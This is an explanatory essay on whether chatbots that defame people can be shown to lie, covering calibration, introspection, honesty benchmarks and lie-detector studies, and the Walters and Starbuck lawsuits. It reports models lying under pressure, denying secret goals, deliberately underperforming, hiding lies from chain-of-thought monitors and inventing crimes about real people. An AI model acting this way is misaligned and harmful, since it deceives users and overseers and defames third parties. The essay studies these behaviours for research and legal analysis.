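The model's internal signals for confidence and accuracy conflicted when a single prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar found a direction for confidence by subtracting the average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence, and did the same for accuracy. The cosine similarity between the two directions reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They call this conflict "reasoning contamination". The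 name may be misleading, since the combined prompt asked for the rating first and they took activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

They then tried to correct the stated figure by steering. They added 11 different notes to the prompt, some urging extreme caution and others self-trust, to get high and low ratings for the same question. Subtracting the activations behind the low ratings from those behind the high ones, and averaging over questions, gave a vector *v*. They added a multiple of it to the activations *h* while the model wrote its rating:

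*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average rating was 45% without steering, 18% with *α* at −0.75 and 86% with *α* at 0.75. For each question, Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of being right, and chose the *α* that should bring the rating to that estimate. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on mathematics problems, in percentage points.

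| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar summarise this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, although their figures range more widely. But the probe estimates how often a model answers a question correctly, not whether it takes a particular answer to be false.

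### Why stated confidence runs high

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They had two 3-billion-parameter models answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in each answer. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it with the right one, left the rest of the text unchanged, and compared the model's activations on the two versions. They concentrated on cases where the model had rated its own wrong answer higher than the right one.

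Removing under 1% of the models' internal connections eliminated 74% to 79% of their preference for high confidence ratings over low ones. Within each model, largely the same components were responsible across three sets of questions. They responded to the answer the model had given, mostly regardless of whether it was right. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these components impose high confidence by default, and that post-training may strengthen this tendency.

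Steering ten of these components cut the small Qwen model's ECE on questions about obscure subjects from 0.492 to 0.111. But a lower ECE doesn't show that the model became better at recognising its mistakes.

Stated confidence looks better founded in a larger model. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues studied Gemma 3 27B in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026). The model's confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (an AUROC of 0.71). They found that the model stores an evaluation of its answer at the token immediately after the answer, before anyone asks for a rating. When they copied the activations at that token from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The stored activations explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for measures based on the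 answer's output probabilities.

Changing the activations just before the answer, where the model selects its first word, had no effect on the rating. In this model, the evaluation behind the stated confidence forms only once the answer is complete. If the landlord's chatbot works the same way, any doubt it could express about the conviction would arise just after it had made the accusation, which is awkward for a claimant. Miao and Ungar used a probe and found a signal before the answer, but it had little connection with what the models said.

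### Does the model know better?

One reading of these experiments is that the model's internal state indicates how doubtful its answer is, but the model misstates that doubt. Miao and Ungar lean this way when they call overconfidence "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Other work supports their claim that the model does not lack the knowledge. Before Cacioli retrained his small model, a probe separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.805, far better than its stated confidence did. Guo and colleagues found that training a model to state calibrated confidence mostly sharpened a pattern already in its activations.

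On the other reading, no part of the system both holds the doubt and chooses the words. Suppose a company's press officer announces that a bridge is safe, while an engineer there has doubts that he never passed on. The company has a serious problem, but the press officer is not lying. Similarly, one set of a model's activations could predict error while another produces "95%". In Miao and Ungar's steering method, the researchers' software carries the information from the first set to the second.

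The difference matters greatly in law because *St. Amant* requires that the defendant in fact entertained serious doubts, and a speaker has hardly entertained a doubt that never reaches the process that chooses the words. A developer who knew that the doubt didn't reach that process and did not fix it might still be careless.

Researchers could help separate the two readings by changing the accuracy signal and checking whether the stated confidence changes. Miao and Ungar instead steered the stated-confidence direction, which shows that this direction controls the rating but not whether the accuracy signal can affect the direction. Kumaran and colleagues' copying experiment comes closer, but they chose the questions by the model's stated confidence. A more direct test would copy activations between questions on which the model states the same confidence but has very different accuracy.

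A dishonest agent sounds surer when a commission depends on it. If a model's stated confidence rose only when exaggeration was rewarded, while its internal confidence did not change, the agent would be a better comparison than the press officer. The same would be true if the model told the landlord it was certain but acted on its doubt, for instance by repeatedly searching for a record it claimed to have found.

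For the small models, the evidence seems to favour a disconnection between their internal state and what they say. Zhao and colleagues found components that inflate confidence in much the same way on every set of questions, which looks more like a fixed tendency than a decision to mislead. Gemma is a harder case because it stores a self-assessment that influences what it says.

### Asking a model about its own state

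If the landlord asked the chatbot whether it had been sure, it could produce a plausible reply just by rereading the conversation, as an outsider would. Researchers therefore plant a known state in the model and check whether the model reports that state.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first posted in 2025), Lindsey, at Anthropic, used a method called concept injection to test whether a model notices a change to its internal state. He recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about a word such as "bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the activations during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one.

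Lindsey set four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. The state must affect the report internally, not through the model reading its own earlier output and inferring the state from it. The model must also register that it is in the state before reporting it, rather than merely say the injected word. Lindsey had only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

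At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. It and the other released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. When the prompt didn't mention injections and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. Lindsey warns that models may invent the details they add, such as how the thought felt.

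Another of his experiments is relevant to admissions of intent. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that point, the model said it had intended the word. So its answer did draw on its earlier activations, but he had artificially created the intention it reported.

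Later experiments cast doubt on what models detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two very large open models. Both often detected an injected thought but could not identify it, and 75% of the Qwen model's wrong guesses were "apple". At one setting, the Qwen model also reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, though it reported injected thoughts more often. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injection in small models made "yes" a more likely answer even to questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment.

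Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models could tell an injected thought from an odd prompt. In some trials they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a topic. Models that had passed the original test often reported an injected thought in these trials. Even when "the text was manipulated" was one of the options, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting only that something is unusual, which a simple alarm could do. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection, and reports evidence that models process the signal further before answering.

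Models also deny internal states that can be detected in their activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the denials in Gemma 3 27B to components that produce "no" unless signs of a disturbance suppress them. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The paper attributes the denials to post-training that teaches models to deny having thoughts. If so, a chatbot's statement that it had no doubts might reflect this training more than its activations.

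In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Over thousands of paired trials, their answers were no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5007), although probes detected the alteration with 75% to 96% accuracy in the two models he probed. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it stated lower confidence in that answer when he had altered its activations (an AUROC of 0.647). *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar failure with an injected pain state, which changed a model's behaviour but almost never appeared in its reports more often than in matched controls.

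These models are much smaller than the leading ones, which may not fail in the same way. Still, the failures show that a model cannot always report what a probe can detect in its internal state.

### Training a model to own up

Training can make a model's reports much more accurate. A model trained to report alterations got all 200 of Ferrara's test trials right, including the half with no alteration. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), OpenAI took a similar approach to misconduct, training models to write a separate confession after the main answer. The reward for honesty in the confession did not depend on how well the model had done the task, so admitting misconduct would not reduce the model's reward. The models rarely failed to report misconduct, which is encouraging, but the rate of false confessions matters as much, because a model that confessed to everything would also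 never miss any.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) measured how often a model denies a secret goal it has and how often it confesses to one it doesn't have. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. They then gave it long tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more, and told it to keep the goal confidential. The original model always denied having a secret goal. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of the tasks that had no secret goal.

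Depending on the task, questioning the model recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of its secret goal. Open questions such as "What is your secret objective?" produced more denials than multiple-choice ones, and questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden goals. The model still pursued its secret goals as successfully as before.

A larger limitation is that the secret goal was in the model's written instructions, so the model could admit it by repeating them. The chatbot has no text in front of it that records a doubt about the applicant's conviction. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) gets closer to an internal state. It describes training many copies of a model to have different known behaviours, such as solving mathematics problems correctly only when given a password, and then training a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. But the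 add-on is trained to report standing habits, not a doubt about one man's record.

### When a model's account of itself deserves weight

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states mixed. It also describes tests in which models used hints planted in the prompt but mentioned them in only a minority of their chains of thought. A model's self-report therefore needs a track record before it deserves much weight. If a model reports a state in a share *h* of the cases where it is present and a share *f* of the cases where it is absent, and the state occurs in a share *π* of all cases, then

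P(state present | model reports it) = *πh* / (*πh* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Lindsey's results give an *h* of about 0.2, and no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with an *f* of up to about 0.03. At these rates, a report can be much stronger evidence than a denial. If half of all cases contain the state, a report raises its probability from 50% to at least 87%, while a denial lowers it only to about 45%. But a report may still leave a rare state unlikely. If the state occurs in one case in a hundred, a report might raise its probability to only 6%.

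Those rates come from artificial injections, so they may not hold for doubts about a criminal conviction. A developer or claimant would need rates for the same model, the same kind of state and similar questions, because leading questions can change the model's answer. Calibrated stated confidence has an advantage because testers can check it against the facts without settling whether the model introspects.

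The report also has to come from the conversation that produced the accusation. If the landlord opens a new chat, pastes in the accusation and asks whether the chatbot had doubted it, the model no longer has the activations that produced the original answer and can only judge the text, as anyone else could. The chatbot's alleged admission in *Starbuck* would have the same problem if it came from a separate conversation.

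## Can lie detectors tell an honest mistake from a lie?

A claimant who can't rely on a chatbot's account of its own state might look for other signs that it lied. A false statement alone doesn't prove a lie, because it could be an honest mistake. A letting agent who has confused two men with similar names may tell a landlord that an applicant has a bad record, and another agent may say the same thing knowing that the record is clean. Only the second agent is lying, because he believes the opposite of what he says. To tell them apart, a lie detector needs some access to what each agent believes.

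### Asking when nothing is at stake

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) infer a model's belief from what it says when it has no reason to lie. They wrote 1,500 test examples, each about a factual claim with a known answer. They ask the model about each claim neutrally three times. For yes-or-no claims, they add two related questions to check that the answers are consistent. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief about the claim.

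Separately, they give the model a reason to say something false about the same claim, for instance in a press statement. Another language model identifies which version of the claim each response supports, and a program compares the results. The model is honest if its statement under pressure matches its belief, and accurate if its belief matches the facts. Earlier tests often confused honesty with accuracy, so a model could look more honest just because it knew more.

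Suppose the landlord had pressed the chatbot for a reason to turn the applicant down, and researchers then applied the same method. The applicant has no criminal conviction in any of these cases.

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| He has a conviction, every time | He has a conviction | Honest but inaccurate |
| He has no conviction, every time | He has a conviction | Lie |
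| Fraud, then theft, then no conviction | He has a conviction | No belief, so not a lie |
| He has no conviction, every time | Declines to say | Evasive, so not a lie |

An invented conviction most likely belongs in the third row. MASK does not count such a statement as a lie, but it would be fraudulent under *Derry v Peek*. MASK's usual score is the share of examples without a lie, so unclear beliefs raise a model's score. In Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public ranking based on the test, evasive answers and missing beliefs account for about 25% to 35% of responses.

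Most of the 30 models that Ren and colleagues tested lied readily. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were less honest (−0.60). Larger models also passed the consistency checks more often, which is some evidence that they have beliefs their statements can contradict.

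The labels seem reasonably reliable. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. After GPT-4o answered, they also asked it whether it had told the truth, using a question meant to take it out of its role. Its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. GPT-4o could have judged this by rereading its answer, so the result is stronger evidence that the labels are accurate than that the model can introspect.

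Some newer models do much better, but the improvement is uneven. The highest score in Scale Labs' ranking is about 96%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3% when it reasons before answering. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and only about 45% for the coding model it describes. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports new runs on seven recent models. Most still fit the old trend towards less honesty with more computing power, but two are far more honest than the trend predicts.

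Honesty has also both risen and fallen across Anthropic's models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's published charts, gives scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, described that model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions, asked it to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the claim to be fairly harmless. This resembles an employee reading out a script he knows is wrong. His motive would not excuse him under *Derry v Peek*, though a court might focus more on whoever wrote the script.

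MASK depends on the model telling the truth when it isn't under pressure to lie. A model that consistently lied about a subject would give the same false answer with or without pressure, and MASK would record it as honest but mistaken. To catch such a model, researchers need a sign of lying that doesn't depend on the model ever telling the truth.

### Detectors that don't take the model's word

Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed one in 2023. After a suspect answer, they asked the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions and recorded a number for each:

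log P(yes) − log P(no)

They then trained a classifier to tell from these numbers whether the model had just lied. The questions can be unrelated to the lie, but the method works only if lying shifts the model's later answers in some regular way. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the method had an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal.

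In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on a model's activations when it was told to be honest and when it was told to deceive. They reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies at a threshold that should flag only 1% of honest answers.

When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt this probe, they could match the reported figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores an answer by averaging the scores of its tokens, so its threshold should come from the averages for whole honest answers. The code instead set the threshold from the pooled scores of individual tokens. Correcting the threshold alone lowered the detection rate on a set of role-playing lies from 96% to 73.2%, which matters if a court is to hear only that the probe "detected" a lie.

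A second language model can also check for lies by reading the suspect model's chain of thought. Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro the reasoning and the answer, but not the system prompt, which might have contained an order to lie. GPT-5.5 Pro rated its confidence that the suspect model was lying from 0 to 10, and they counted 8 or above as a detection.

They added their own probe, Did-You-Lie. They ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activations at the word "yes" or "no". The training examples include models told to lie and then either confess or deny it, so the probe can learn signs of lying that don't depend on a confession.

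### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Cooney and colleagues compare detectors by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of lies flagged + share of honest answers passed)

A detector that flags nothing scores 0.5, and so does one that flags everything. The measure gives lies and honest answers equal weight, however common each is, but it doesn't show how a detector's errors divide between missed lies and wrongly flagged honest answers. A score of 0.65 might mean that a detector gets 65% of each group right, or that it catches 31% of the lies and passes 99% of the honest answers. A developer accused of fraud would much prefer the second detector, because it wrongly flags 1% of honest answers rather than 35%.

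The first set of tests used trivia questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. For each question, the researchers collected one answer under a system prompt that encouraged honesty and another under a prompt that used pressure, role play or a direct order to encourage lying. They tested 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The judge scored 0.98 on several of the large reasoning models but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning in the same way and so gives the judge little to read.

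Chatbots that lie without being told to are a harder case. Cooney and colleagues studied this by training 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known behaviour so that researchers can test detectors on them. They started from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters and used seven hidden behaviours across the 13 organisms. One organism invented academic citations when asked about AI safety, another deliberately got mathematics questions wrong if they were in English, and another assumed that every user was a woman. Each organism would deny its behaviour when asked.

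To make an organism, the researchers instructed a model to show the behaviour and collected its responses. They then trained the model to give those responses without the instructions. The three detectors that don't read the chain of thought did much worse on the resulting lies. The figures below are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
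|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

In the first row, the probe ranked lies above honest answers less reliably than before, though still well above chance. The researchers had also set its threshold on ordinary requests, and that threshold no longer fell between the lies and the honest answers. A better threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy, but setting one would require labelled examples of the right kind of lie.

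Training explains only part of the decline. The researchers also prompted an ordinary Qwen model to assume the user's gender and deny knowing it. Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe and the unrelated-questions detector were already near chance on these prompted lies, so they seem unable to detect lies of this style. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the same lies, which suggests that training did cause its decline.

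The judge that read the chain of thought reached 0.82 on the trained lies. That score is partly an artefact, because the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, which gave an advantage to a judge that could read the reasoning. In one of these responses, the model reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing it, then told the user it had no information about her gender.

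Cooney and colleagues also didn't tell the models to hide their lies from the judge, which some models may be good at. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A more ordinary problem is that the landlord's chatbot, if it wrote out any reasoning, might include the same invented conviction there as in its answer.

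### Proving that the test model is lying

Someone testing a polygraph can hand a volunteer a playing card, tell him to deny having it, and be sure that he knows which card he holds. Researchers who train a model to say that the sky is green can't be as sure what it believes. The model might still believe that the sky is blue, it might have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex. Only the first case is a lie. If a test labels every false answer a lie, a detector that correctly doesn't flag the other two cases will be scored as wrong.

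Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Many were based on Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. The ordinary version, with no hidden behaviour, falsely claimed to have four of the behaviours in response to 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. The ordinary Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%.

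They tested whether the belief affected how their own organisms did other tasks. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, where the past participle depends on the speaker's gender, the model trained to assume a female user chose the feminine "allée". Over many such tasks, the organisms built on the newer Qwen model showed the trained assumption 78% of the time, and those built on the older one 60%. The organisms that got English mathematics questions wrong were more consistent, and reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar problems. This test is similar to Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal to test a belief by its use, and it gives better evidence than the denial alone.

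The method is also circular. To label a statement as a lie, the researchers must show that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a kind of lie detection. Their tests can therefore contain only lies that some method has already caught. They can't include a lie if the model's contrary belief left no trace in its reasoning or other behaviour. Nobody knows how well the detectors would do on such lies, but they may well do worse than on the lies in the tests.

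Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors will be one of several tools for finding models that behave badly. This could work even if they picked up general misbehaviour instead of lying. The strong hope is that detectors will support confident claims about belief, for instance that a model is at least 95% likely not to believe it has a certain goal. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods fall well short of the strong hope, but that the weak one remains plausible.

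The weak hope could be enough for a regulator choosing which chatbots to inspect. Someone suing for deceit needs something much closer to the strong hope, because he has to show what the speaker believed about a particular statement. Even on prompted lies, the best detector that did not use the model's reasoning had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models tested.

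The tests also leave out most honest mistakes. The trivia set contains only questions the model gets right when asked neutrally, so its honest answers are nearly all true and its lies nearly all false. A detector could score well by recognising false answers, even if it couldn't tell a lie from an error. A better test for the landlord's case would add false answers that the model consistently gives under neutral questioning. If the detector flagged those as often as lies, a court would learn little about belief from it.

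### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) covers more kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, some of which lie because of their prompts and others because of their training. Activation probes performed near chance in many of its settings. In the hardest setting, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. A judge reading the transcript can't detect these lies, because "I do not know" looks the same whether or not it is true.

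The labels in such collections are uncertain too. Cooney and colleagues had a model check a related set from *Liars' Bench*, in which models gave wrong answers to hazardous questions. The checking model disagreed with the supposedly correct answer for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The researchers aren't sure how much this affects the published results.

Anthropic's *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, from November 2025, tested detectors on some of the company's own models. Cooney and colleagues report that probes of Goldowsky-Dill's type performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also note that both this study and *Liars' Bench* count a model's statement as a lie if the model holds the contrary belief in any context, even if it doesn't hold that belief in the conversation where it makes the statement.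 By that standard, a letting agent who wrongly says an applicant has a bad record would be lying if he had read the applicant's clean record last year and since forgotten it.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, returned to the false denials in *Liars' Bench*. They had models play honest and deceptive characters, then subtracted the average activations for the honest roles from those for the deceptive ones to get a persona direction, which needs no labelled lies. On Llama 3.3 70B, the broadest version of this direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 across the *Liars' Bench* sets they used and one other, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one set and tested on the others.

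But the persona directions mostly responded to the wording of the answers. One version, which Al Zami and colleagues built from roles about knowing and not knowing, was detecting the words "I don't know". It flagged 88% of the lies in the hazardous-question set, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know.

Their second idea was to measure whether the model had an answer. They wrote 60 questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They followed every question with the same denial, written as the model's reply, so that the reply's wording could not reveal which set the question came from. The difference between the two sets of activations is a knowledge direction. They tested it on lies and honest denials with the same wording (for Gemma, only the opening sentence was the same), and compared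 its AUROC with those of 1,000 random directions.

| Model | Knowledge direction | Top of the random range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The last column shows the upper end of the range containing 95% of the random directions' scores. On Llama, a random direction could reach 0.73, which would look like a modest success without this comparison. The knowledge direction beat the random ones clearly on two models and narrowly on Qwen. It did not beat them on Gemma, although only 34 lies were available there. The lies and the honest denials were also answers to different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the subject of the questions instead of what the model knew.

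This is still the most relevant of these experiments for the landlord, because it compares a speaker who knows with one who doesn't while both say the same thing. But the clearest results for the knowledge direction concern models that deny knowledge they have, and her chatbot claimed knowledge it lacked. If a similar signal could show that the chatbot had no answer when it named a conviction, that would be evidence of fabrication, which Justice White thought could defeat a claim of good faith.

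### When the detector finds nothing

If the developer runs a detector on the conversation with the landlord and it reports no lie, the detector may have missed one. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model, and the best caught 47%.

Even a perfect lie detector could miss negligence. It would rightly pass the letting agent who misread the list of court hearings, because he believed what he said. It would also pass an agent who heard the story in a pub, thought it might well be true and repeated it as fact without checking, because he did not believe the opposite of what he said. Yet negligence is usually what a private person like the applicant has to prove.

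The developer couldn't establish good faith with a lie detector either, because a clean reading shows only that the detector found no contrary belief. A chatbot with no view about the applicant would pass, even though it had no sincere belief in what it said. Lord Herschell's speaker who shuts his eyes to the facts would also pass, because he has avoided learning anything that would contradict him.

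## Whose state of mind do courts examine when a chatbot says something false?

In the chatbot defamation cases so far, plaintiffs have mostly argued about what people at the company knew. Even a claimant who could tell with certainty whether the model was lying would still have to persuade a court that the model's state of mind was the relevant one.

### The lawsuit that ChatGPT invented

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news site called AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against the attorney general of Washington State. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) recounts the conversation. Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then sent a link to the complaint, and ChatGPT responded that it could not open it.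 After he tried the same link twice more, ChatGPT responded that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. According to Walters's *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), ChatGPT also supplied the full text of a complaint against Walters in a nonexistent case.

Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI anyway, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three independent reasons, according to the media-law blog Inforrm.

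One was Cason's holding that a reasonable person in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, he had seen OpenAI's warnings, and ChatGPT had told him that its information ended in September 2021, before the lawsuit he had asked about was filed. Another concerned damages. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Walters conceded he had suffered no actual loss. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction.

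The remaining reason was that Walters had not proved fault. Cason considered him a public figure, as OpenAI had argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), so he had to prove actual malice. Walters had objected that nobody was discussing embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT invented it. His objection has some merit, because if it is ignored, a chatbot could raise a person's burden of proof by inventing a scandal close enough to his work. But Walters's status did not decide the case, because Cason found that Walters had not proved even negligence.

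Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew the model would produce falsehoods. Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Walters's theory would make a developer liable for every error no matter how much care it took, which is strict liability. This seems right as far as it goes. A restaurant owner knows that some customer will eventually fall ill, but she is negligent only if she skips a precaution that a careful owner would take. Walters offered no evidence of what precautions a reasonable publisher would have taken in OpenAI's position, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to prevent errors industry-leading.

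A better-prepared plaintiff could fill that gap by showing that a developer had an inexpensive way to identify doubtful claims and chose not to use it. The calibration experiments would help him show this. Comparing a developer to its industry is difficult, according to Goldman's blog, because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the standard itself. Proof of losses would also help the plaintiff. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI-generated summary stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and it says customers cancelled contracts as a result.

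Walters argued that OpenAI's own warnings were evidence of actual malice. In his brief, he quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth", and compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story by saying that it may not be true. According to AEI, Cason thought Walters had to show that someone at the company could have known this particular answer was probably wrong, and he had not.

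OpenAI differs from the gossip because he doubts the particular story he is telling, while OpenAI's warning covers everything ChatGPT writes and applies equally to Einstein's birthday and to Walters's supposed crime. ChatGPT's internal confidence, however, concerns a particular statement. If its confidence in the embezzlement claim was very low, OpenAI had at least a potential way of knowing that the claim was probably false, though Walters would still have needed to show that somebody at OpenAI had checked it.

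### What a warning can do

OpenAI's disclaimers helped it in *Walters* because they affected how a reasonable reader would understand the output and were evidence that the company had tried to prevent harm. According to Goldman's blog, if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind are finished.

In September 2026, however, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in northern Illinois allowed a libel claim to proceed over Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reproduces much of his decision. James Keene, whose work as an FBI informant in prison inspired the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that the summaries described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The summaries cited a Wikipedia page that contained no such claim.

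Google pointed to its warning that AI Overviews "may include mistakes". Keene's lawyer said his test searches showed no warning, so Durkin left the matter for later. Durkin also thought the situation was very different from Riehl's, because someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants a fact and has no particular reason to distrust the answer. Google argued that users could click through to Wikipedia and find the mistake, but Durkin thought many would not, because a citation makes further research look unnecessary.

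The landlord falls between these two readers. She chose to use a chatbot and may have seen a warning, but nothing in the conversation suggested that this answer was worse than the others. A standing disclaimer doesn't help her decide which answers to check. Inforrm expects disclaimers to lose some of their force as people come to trust AI more, and seeing the same warning repeatedly will probably weaken it too.

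### Bringing knowledge home

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, says that, unlike Walters, he can prove he notified the company. In December 2023 he learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote to him that she had tried and failed to help and had handed in her resignation. In the summer of 2025 he sent two letters that reached Google's legal department. He is suing over 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools produced after the second letter, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations of rape, child neglect and taking part in the Capitol riot of January 2021.

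In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). On a motion to dismiss, a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks only whether he could possibly win. The decision therefore gives little indication of how the case will end. Google had also assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that.

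For purposes of the motion, both sides accepted that Starbuck was a public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice. Adams explained that if the defendant is an institution, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had that state of mind. Courts say it must be "brought home" to them. At a newspaper, those people are usually a reporter and an editor. It is much less obvious who they are at Google, where presumably nobody wrote or approved the sentence about Starbuck shooting a man in the leg. Adams acknowledged that there is very little case law on how the rule applies to AI.

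Google objected that Starbuck's letters went to its lawyers, not its engineers. Judge Adams was not convinced that the lawyers had no responsibility for policing the outputs. The judge thought it possible that the letters identified the same 22 claims, and that the right people read them and did nothing. Neither side had given the court the letters.

Both letters came before all 22 outputs, so they can only have described earlier versions of the claims. That may not matter much if the chatbot kept repeating the same claims. If it made up a new crime each time, Google's staff could not have learned from a letter about one accusation that the next one was false. But they would have learned that their product made up crimes about this particular man. That is much more specific than knowing that chatbots make mistakes, and someone who learned it might well have had serious doubts about the next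 accusation.

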